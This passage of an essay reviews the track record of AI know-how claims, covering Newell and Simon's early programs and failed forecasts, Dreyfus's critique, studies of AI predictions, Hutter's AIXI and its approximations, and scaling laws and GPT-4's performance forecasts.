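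One axiom, for example, is "(p or p) implies p". Replacing p with not-p gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so the program could rewrite the left side as "p implies not-p". The result, "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", is one of the theorems in the chapter and means that a statement that implies its own falsehood is false.

Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. It relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a proof but do not guarantee one. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. Wang used a decision procedure, a mechanical method that settles every problem of a given kind. Such procedures exist for this part of logic but not for most problems people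 face, so Wang's program, though better at proving these theorems, offered less hope of a general method, which Newell and Simon cared about more. With Shaw, they presented their work in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) as an account of how people think.

Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, written in December 1958, described a more ambitious program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). Logic Theorist handled only logic, whereas GPS kept its method separate from its subject. A person gave it the starting point, the goal, the permitted moves and a table of which moves reduce which kinds of difference. GPS used means-ends analysis, in which it compared its current position with the goal, picked a difference and looked for a move that would reduce it. If that move was not possible from the current position, reaching a position where it was possible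 became a new, smaller goal.

The teaching page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a trace of GPS working on a small logic puzzle. The program had to turn "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

1. The two halves were in the wrong order. A rule for swapping the halves of an "and" gave "(if not-P then Q) and R".
2. The right half now matched, but the left half had an "if" where the goal had an "or". GPS tried a rule that relates "or" to "and". The rule didn't fit, and making it fit looked no easier than the problem GPS was trying to solve, so it dropped the attempt.
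3. Another rule turns "if not-P then Q" into "P or Q", which gave "(P or Q) and R".
4. Swapping P and Q gave the goal.

The same procedure solved the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. One program had handled two unrelated subjects, which was a good reason to be impressed. But a person had already decided what counted as a move and which differences mattered, and making those decisions is much of the work of solving most real problems.

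### From two programs to a theory of intelligence

According to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, Newell and Simon had concluded by 1955 that strings of bits in a computer could stand for features of the real world as well as for numbers. A program could then express how those features were related and draw conclusions about them. Newell and Simon stated this idea in 1976 as the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores, combines and changes symbols according to rules. The hypothesis holds that being such a system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, provided the system is large enough and suitably organised.

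If the hypothesis is true, Logic Theorist and a human mathematician are machines of the same kind, and the mathematician has more symbols and better rules. Researchers could then get from one to the other by adding to what already works, which is why a program that proved elementary theorems could seem like an early version of a general intelligence.

But the hypothesis does not specify which symbols and rules a builder should use. In a 1961 panel discussion, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain, if the brain is a machine. He added that someone would first have to describe the brain exactly, and that nobody could. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the discussion in a review of early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy.

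### The predictions and how they turned out

Simon and Newell gave each of their four predictions ten years, so all of them fell due in November 1967.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997, almost 30 years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra open since the 1930s, about 29 years late; people had stated the conjecture |
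| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No clear date, because the prediction did not say which critics or how many; no general acceptance by 1967 |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | False in 1967; programs became common in psychology, but most theories still take other forms |

Some contemporaries objected at once, including Richard Bellman, the RAND mathematician who had invented dynamic programming, a method for breaking large decisions into smaller ones. In *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), he sarcastically advised would-be prophets never to make negative predictions. In their *Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell said he had accused them of making incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist predictions. Simon largely stood by his position. Forty years later,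 Simon (1998) told a philosopher who had asked about the chess prediction to read the whole article to understand the reasons for it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that he continued to regard programs that simulate thought as psychological theories, as much theories as the equations of physics are.

Simon also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, when it appeared in a book of his, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground. This reading seems too generous, because in economics a worker can have a comparative advantage in a job that somebody else does better, as long as the other person's time is worth more elsewhere.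 Simon was therefore predicting which jobs people would still hold, without limiting his claim about what machines could do. That claim was plainly false by 1980, or by 1985 if dated to the book.

### Why the programs stalled

Chess illustrates the difficulty. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking ahead four half-moves (two by each side) means considering 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million. Looking ahead ten means considering 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. At a million positions a second, far faster than any machine of the 1950s, a computer would need about 87 years to examine them all. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in about a month, but in any fixed amount of time it could look fewer than two half-moves further ahead. This growth, called the combinatorial explosion, affects every program that searches through sequences of steps, including one that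 looks for proofs.

Heuristics were meant to prevent the explosion by discarding unpromising moves, but good ones proved hard to write. According to Dreyfus, Newell said in 1955 that the mechanisms he proposed for chess were so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. By 1958 he, Shaw and Simon had a chess program, not yet fully debugged, and wrote that it would take only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs to produce important theorems and worthwhile music. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program in 35 moves.

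Besides search, programs had to deal with the need for everyday knowledge. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. The reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here because toy boxes are too big to fit inside writing pens. Dictionaries don't include this fact, and a translator needs an enormous number of facts like it. Programmers would have to write them all down and give the machine a way to find the right one when needed, or invent a machine that could learn them. Neither GPS nor Logic Theorist faced this problem, because their puzzles came with all the relevant facts included. Simon and Newell had seen part of the difficulty. They admitted that computing had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines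 that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes.

The same thing happened elsewhere in the field. Herbert Gelernter's program proved theorems in school geometry in 1959, and the next year he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine was doing so by 1963. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation, and in 1966 an official committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. The government then cancelled the funding.

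In a paper of December 1962, which Dreyfus quotes, Newell himself listed problems in organising the chess program, Logic Theorist and GPS, and acknowledged that most were still wholly or partly unsolved. The list showed that the three men did not know how to build general intelligence.

### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel thought machine translation researchers had been so hopeful because they solved many problems in their first year, which made a working system seem close. But those were the easiest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success, optimism and disappointment in every branch of AI he examined. He later called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel. A researcher who commits it assumes that an early success is the first part of a continuous path to the goal, when the success gives no reason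 to think that more of the same work will get there.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He defended Simon against the suggestion that he had misled people, and accused Dreyfus of knowing almost nothing about programming. Three of Papert's objections remain important.

Papert complained that Dreyfus never said how he measured progress, or how much progress would refute the charge of stagnation. A field that turns from building whole machines to solving technical problems may look stagnant to an outsider even though it is maturing. Papert compared early aviators, who built complete aeroplanes, with the specialists who later worked on supersonic airliners and could not have built one alone.

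He also objected that Dreyfus treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some could play to some degree. He added that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from very small ones, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. A chess program beat Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

Later events supported Papert's second and third objections. A chess program can skip lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, which in the best case reduces 35¹⁰ positions to about 105 million. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. Computers therefore succeeded at chess through better search on much bigger machines, as Papert's argument allowed.

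Dreyfus made a good criticism of one method but wrongly treated it as a limit on all methods. He wrote in 1965 that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that the long-run answer lay in machines that were not digital. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reply that digital computers have since beaten everyone at chess, translated most texts intelligibly and won the quiz show Jeopardy!. In their view, Dreyfus failed to foresee that researchers would invent new methods. Muehlhauser adds that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. Shannon was more careful, suggesting in 1961 that recognising patterns might need machines that spread each function over many components. Today's neural networks, which run on digital computers,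 resemble such machines.

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless judge that Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, and for the right reasons, and Muehlhauser agrees. They disagree about whether people should have believed him. Armstrong and colleagues think that a reader in 1965 could reasonably have rejected an outsider who contradicted the experts so dogmatically. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found the paper persuasive, though he admits that he cannot forget what happened next. Muehlhauser has the better case, because a reader could check, without trusting Dreyfus's judgement, that the chess program had lost to a child.

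### When progress is continuous and measured

The fallacy is easiest to see where researchers have one success followed by a long gap. Chess programs after the 1960s, by contrast, improved over decades, and anyone could measure the improvement because tournaments rated programs on the same scale as human players. A person who extrapolated those ratings in the 1980s had good grounds for expecting a computer champion and would not have been committing the fallacy, because each year's ratings showed whether the improvement was continuing.

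Many early researchers, however, wanted machines to play chess because they believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human intelligence, according to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. Deep Blue became champion but could do nothing else. Progress in chess had been steady and well measured, and the first-step fallacy was to believe that it was also progress towards general intelligence.

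A measured trend therefore answers half of Dreyfus's objection, because it gives a reason to expect the measured quantity to keep improving, at least for a while. Concluding that AGI will follow requires a separate argument that the quantity depends on everything AGI requires, including whatever the present method does badly. Scores on many different tasks support that argument better than a score on one, but they support it less if all the tasks share a feature that real work lacks, as the puzzles for GPS did.

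Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, draw a related distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that more money and labour will reliably complete, and people forecast it fairly well. Nobody can forecast an insight in the same way, which is why mathematicians decline to say when the Riemann hypothesis will be proved. Predictions of AGI based on the growth of computing power assume that it needs only grind. Armstrong and Sotala accept that this may be true but found that forecasters often gave no argument for it.

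### What studies of old forecasts found

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, collected by two researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range and the median where several experts had answered. The resulting dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern. A popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death found little support in the data, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

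The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether the forecast relied on expert authority. An expert who gave an argument for his date was therefore counted as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil and four others were counted in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because the data were public. The 2014 study had repeated the finding, so its version is unsupported too.

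Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by who made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of the predictions put it 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% put it more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. The samples were very small, but the difference is unsurprising, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. For the same reason, a developer's staff are likely to come from the more optimistic part of the field.

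Muehlhauser instead read histories of AI and looked up famous predictions in their original context. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers exaggerate it. In 1970, for example, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article misspelled the name of the robot it was about. Even then, the most vocal optimists did not represent the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later still. The 1980s boom was mostly in expert systems, which are programs for narrow commercial tasks, and Muehlhauser found little sign that researchers then expected them to lead to AGI.

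He also found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in one version of the database came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (only five forecasts), a close-knit circle of futurists, and people whom one blogger had interviewed. With so few independent sources, a pattern in the data may reflect who chose to publish a date or whom the collectors knew. Open Philanthropy had similar trouble when it later looked for lessons in long-range forecasts on other subjects, because forecasters had often stated their predictions too vaguely to score and rarely said how confident they were.

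### Experts who expected too little

More recent forecasts are easier to score, because researchers have asked experts about specific tasks. In a 2016 survey, experts estimated when each of a list of milestones would be feasible. Levermore (2023) checked the estimates and found that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The experts had been fairly good at judging which areas would advance fastest. The scoring relied on one person's judgement, and several milestones were open to interpretation.

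Forecasters also expected AI systems to take much longer than they did to pass several benchmarks, including MATH, a test made up of problems from school mathematics competitions.

Recent forecasters have been too cautious about some defined tests, so a critic can no longer assume that experts are always too optimistic. This does not cancel out the errors of the 1950s, because Simon was too optimistic about something different, machines that could do all human work. Someone could make both mistakes at once, by underestimating how well AI will do on next year's test and overestimating what a pass would mean.

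### What the record says about one developer

Newell, Simon and Shaw knew how to build a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. Others could examine their method, and Wang improved on the result. For general intelligence they had a theory and some encouraging parts, which they mistook for most of a method. They were able people with working programs, and Simon later won a Nobel prize. But their ability and sincere confidence were weak evidence that they could build general intelligence, just as Teller's had been weak evidence that he could build the Super.

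Their example is weak evidence about whether a developer today is wrong. Simon's mistakes count against a company only if it shares the feature that caused them, just as Langley's crashes did not show that the Wrights would fail. That feature was his lack of any tested reason to think that methods for small, tidy problems would work on large, untidy ones. A developer can give such a reason if it has one, but without one its claim is no better supported than Simon's, however different its machines are.

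A forecaster can also get the date wrong while knowing the method, but in 1957 Simon knew neither when a computer would win at chess nor how. Deep Blue won almost 30 years later than he had predicted, largely through fast search on special-purpose chips, with little of the humanlike selectivity that he had expected to matter.

A developer's own forecasts are better evidence than the field's, provided someone else scores them. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, published predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess them, allowing two extra years for the predictions to come true. About 42% of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true", which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific claims. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned scored him 102 out of 108.

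## AIXI: a complete theory with no buildable machine

Newell and Simon had working programs and hoped to extend them to general intelligence. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind, began instead with theory. His 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defined an ideal agent, later known as AIXI, and argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. No computer can run AIXI, although its definition fits on one line.

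### Solomonoff induction

AIXI builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Someone who has seen the digits 0101010101 expects a 0 next. Many computer programs print strings that begin this way. A short one repeats "01" for ever, while a longer one prints five pairs and then only ones. Solomonoff's method keeps every program that fits the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for 1,024 times less. The total weight of a string x is:

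M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next digit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter explains why this works so well. Suppose a random source produces the digits and a program of K bits can describe the source. The squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over an infinite sequence, then have an expected total of at most ½ ln 2 × K, apart from a fixed constant. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that limit is about 347. The total can stay finite only if the gaps shrink towards zero, so the predictions become accurate. Hutter considers sequence prediction solved if one ignores the computation it requires.

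### The AIXI equation

An agent has to act as well as predict. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice at time t as:

aₜ* = arg max_(aₜ) Σ_(oₜrₜ) … max_(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ_(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

- a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is how many steps beyond the present one the agent looks ahead.
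- q is a program that might be running the agent's world. The last sum covers every q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ. In other words, when a universal computer U runs q on the agent's actions, it prints exactly the past observations and rewards and the imagined future ones.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weight.
- The square brackets hold the total reward in one imagined future.
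- Each Σ over o and r adds up the possible responses of the world, and each max assumes that the agent will choose its best action at that step. "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest total.

Suppose a box has two buttons. The agent has pressed the left one once and received 1 point. Infinitely many programs fit this history, but imagine that only three do.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left now pays | Right now pays |
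|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 bits | 4/64 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 2/64 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent has one press remaining, the left button scores 4/64 + 2/64 = 6/64 and the right button scores 2 × 2/64 = 4/64, so AIXI presses the left button.

With three presses left, AIXI presses the right button. If B is the true program, the agent finds this out at once and earns 6 points, which contributes 6 × 2/64 = 12/64. If A is true, it loses one press, goes back to the left button and earns 2 points, which contributes 8/64. The total is 20/64, and no plan that begins with the left button scores more than 18/64. AIXI therefore tries a button that probably earns nothing, because it has enough presses left to use what it learns, and it does this without a separate rule telling it to explore.

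### What Hutter proved

AIXI earns the highest expected reward of any agent, averaged over all computable worlds with Solomonoff's weights. This follows almost directly from its definition, since the equation picks the action that maximises that average. Hutter also conjectured that no program could learn to solve problems significantly faster. He showed that no agent can approach the best possible long-run reward in every world. For example, if one of two doors leads to a room with no rewards and no exit, an agent may choose that door before it has any evidence.

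Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every world and better in some. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that every agent, even one that always presses the same button, has this property when the comparison covers all computable worlds.

No computer can work out AIXI's choice exactly, because the last sum covers every possible program. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can approximate the sum by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Its answer will eventually settle on the right action, but nobody can tell when it has.

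### AIXItl and the cost of trying everything

Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. The user sets a maximum program length l, a maximum running time t for each decision and a maximum length for proofs.

1. AIXItl generates every string up to the maximum proof length and picks out the valid proofs that some program never overstates the reward it can expect. It keeps those programs if they are no longer than l.
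2. At each decision, it runs all of them for up to t steps. Each program suggests an action and claims an expected reward.
3. AIXItl takes the action with the highest claim.

By this measure of claimed reward, AIXItl does at least as well as any program that has such a proof and stays within the limits. Each decision takes time proportional to t × 2^l. For l = 100 bits, about the length of a thirteen-letter word stored as text, 2^l is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even if every program needed only one step, a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action. Adding ten bits would raise that to about 41 million years. The search for proofs, which happens once at the start, takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

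AIXItl is close to a recipe for AGI, since Hutter wrote down the steps and none of them contains an unsolved problem. A developer who knows how to build AGI but lacks the chips could raise money for them, whereas no one could buy enough computing power to run AIXItl with useful programs. Programs of 1,000 bits would require more than 10³⁰⁰ steps per decision, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the numbers inside a large language model take up billions of bits. Hutter therefore can't be said to know how to build AGI in the same sense, because a team would still have to invent a way to find a good program without trying them all.

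Chess has the same gap between defining an ideal player and having a practical way to build it. Perfect play means choosing the move with the best guaranteed result against a perfect opponent. That definition is correct and complete, but Deep Blue's engineers still had to work out which moves the machine could safely leave out of its search.

### A version that played Pac-Man

Veness and colleagues, who included Hutter, replaced both impossible parts of the equation with approximations a computer could handle. The first part was planning, where, as in chess, the number of possible futures grows too quickly to check them all. Their program used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures at random and spends more time on actions that have gone well in earlier samples. With enough samples, its estimates converge on the true values.

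Veness and colleagues replaced the second part, the sum over all programs, with context-tree weighting, which averages over a much smaller set of models. Each model predicts the next bit from the last few bits of the agent's history, and simpler models receive more weight. The method shares arithmetic between the models, so a computer can calculate the average quickly without running them one by one.

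They tested the agent on mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could sense only part of its surroundings. It learned each game from experience, without being given the rules, and played most of the smaller ones nearly perfectly. In Pac-Man it learned to find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

This was real but partial progress, because one design learned several different games. Veness and colleagues concluded that the theory could motivate practical algorithms. But the agent's generality depends on its set of models. A theorem in their paper implies that if the mixture of these models predicts a world badly, the set contains no good model of that world. Models that use only a few recent bits can describe a small maze, but they can't represent most of what people know. Like the General Problem Solver's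 success on small puzzles, the agent's success on these games gives little reason to expect the method to work on larger problems.

### When the starting weights are bad

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In another language, program A in the button example might take 5 bits and program B only 4. With one press remaining, AIXI would then choose the right button instead of the left. The choice of language matters little for prediction in the long run, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that no such limit applies to AIXI.

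They constructed a language that makes AIXI obey any computable rule of behaviour, however foolish. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The language gives about 91% of the weight to a world that behaves normally until the agent breaks the rule, then gives no reward ever again. While the agent obeys, this world produces the same evidence as the ordinary ones, so its weight never falls. The agent therefore expects a reward for breaking the rule only from the remaining 9%, which makes breaking it worth at most 0.09. If the agent expects more than 0.1 from obeying, it never breaks the rule, even if breaking it would in fact bring the full reward of 1.

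Leike and Hutter call the language in a related example unnatural, and note that adding extra exploration to AIXI can reduce the problem. But there is no accepted test for which languages are natural, so there is no agreed way to rule out a contrived one like this. Leike and Hutter also showed that the choice of language affects a measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable worlds. AIXI can score close to the minimum when measured with a different language. AIXI is therefore a less definite target than its single equation suggests, and Leike and Hutter call it "a relative theory".

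### A guide for builders, or the part they need left out

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter and Legg co-wrote, is the fullest recent defence of AIXI. It treats AIXI as an upper limit on machine intelligence that helps show what even a very advanced system could not do, such as learn from less data than the theory allows. The paper compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine, and concedes that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

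The comparison with thermodynamics makes AIXI seem more useful than it is. An engineer can calculate a heat engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures and then measure how far a real engine falls short. Nobody can compute AIXI's score, so developers cannot use it to measure how far their own systems are from the ideal.

*Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) makes the critics' case about prediction, calling Solomonoff induction the gold standard but "completely unsuitable for any practical implementation". It looks for predictors that run quickly and make few mistakes on a narrower range of sequences. Other researchers are still working to fix AIXI's definition. AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable worlds, and AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot represent a world that contains it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that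 are part of their world and share it with similar agents. The extended theory is a better ideal, but it still needs a fast approximation.

### Do language models approximate the ideal?

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove that large language models already approximate Solomonoff induction. If they are right, developers might have found the missing shortcut without looking for it. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, so Wan and Mei build a program that contains the compressed text and uses the model to unpack it. Better prediction makes the program shorter, which increases its Solomonoff weight.

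The proof supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. Any predictor, even one that only counts letters, can be turned into such a program, and a larger weight may still be far from Solomonoff's total. Wan and Mei also treat the trained model as part of the universal computer, so its billions of bits are not counted in the program's length.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that a network trained perfectly on many kinds of sequence would predict by averaging over all the processes that might have produced the data, as Solomonoff's method does. But the weight each process gets in that average depends on how often it appears in the training data, and real networks only approximate the average. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) used universal Turing machines to generate training data closer to Solomonoff's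 ideal, and found signs that networks could learn general prediction strategies from it.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) tested 26 versions of language models on digit sequences produced by a known set of small programs. It compared each model with a simple code that learns only how often each digit occurs. A mixture of predictors that gave this code a tenth of its weight could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model 36.5. Such short sequences are a harsh test of a theory whose guarantees apply in the long run, but over 256 digits some models kept falling further behind, which a true mixture containing the code would not do. The largest model had only 35 billion parameters, and Zenil promotes a rival approach, so other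 researchers need to repeat the test on larger models.

Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that even a very close approximation might not be safe to rely on. If a predictor's total loss is only a thousandth of a bit worse than the ideal, its extra prediction error is also tiny when averaged over worlds with Solomonoff's weights. But in a single world that takes K bits to describe, the extra error can grow in proportion to 2^K. Ignoring constants, the extra error could reach about 1,000 in a 20-bit world and a million in a 30-bit one. These errors occur in situations so rare in training that they hardly affect the average. A developer with excellent average scores would therefore need separate evidence that its system can handle unfamiliar work.

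## Scaling laws and reasoning training: what developers could predict and others could repeat

Hutter could define an ideal agent but could not build it. Companies that train large language models can build working systems, but nobody has a full theory of why they work. The companies can still predict one property of a model before they train it, and other laboratories have repeated the training method that made these models much better at mathematics and programming. These two achievements are the strongest evidence that AI developers have some of the know-how they claim.

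### What loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69, and if p is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

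Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, meaning the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that the model cannot score well by memorizing it.

### Two scaling laws and their corrections

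In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss (a measure of prediction error) fell along smooth curves. With enough training text, doubling the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) cut the loss by about 5%, whether the model was small or large. Some of these trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range.

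The paper also advised developers to use a tenfold increase in computing power to make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind's Gopher, a typical model of the following period, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

That advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion. They fitted this formula:

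L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below, because what people write next is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and the limited amount of training text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In their formula, the model term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or 0.083, and the text term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. For Gopher, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99. Chinchilla used about as much computing power as Gopher and beat it on most tests, although it was a quarter of the size.

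The Hoffmann formula needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from one of the paper's graphs and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. Their own fit was:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97 instead of 1.94. The difference is larger for a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its text, which would take a hundred times the computing power to train. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for that model, and the corrected one predicts 1.89. The original prediction is below the lowest loss that the corrected formula allows for a model of any size.

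In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and traced its error to technical choices, such as how the original researchers had counted the computation in the last layer and tuned the small models. Extrapolating from a smooth curve can therefore mislead if something about the small experiments does not carry over to large ones.

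Both formulas also count tokens without regard to their quality. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. In their largest training runs, better text had reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Those runs used only about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's computing power, and the tests were fairly easy. If the result holds at larger scale, much of a developer's practical knowledge is about choosing and cleaning text, and companies rarely publish how they do this.

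### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known advance prediction in the field. The company trained a series of small models with the method it planned to use for GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It then fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is computing power, b is negative and c is the floor that the loss approaches as computing power grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve, without looking at any results from that run, to predict the model's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very close.

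Predicting loss on code does not tell a customer whether the model can write programs. OpenAI therefore made a second forecast, for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that a computer marks by running the answers. This time it used models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The formula was:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in C halves the left-hand side. If that side equals 2 for a small model, the model's typical pass rate is e^(−2), or 14%. Ten times the computing power lowers it to 1 and raises the pass rate to 37%. With a hundred times the computing power, the pass rate is 61%, and with a thousand times, it is 78%.

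OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

OpenAI left out the 15 problems because it could only estimate a pass rate for problems its small models solved at least occasionally. If a small model fails every time, ln(pass rate) is undefined and there is nothing to extrapolate. OpenAI could therefore use this method to predict how an existing ability would grow, but not when a new one would appear.

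The report also describes a task where extending the trend from earlier models would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-4. In this task, called Hindsight Neglect, a person takes a bet, and the model must say whether the decision was sensible given the odds. Someone who risks $100 on a 5% chance of winning $10 has made a bad decision even if he wins. Earlier models got worse at this task as they got bigger, because they judged the decision by its outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

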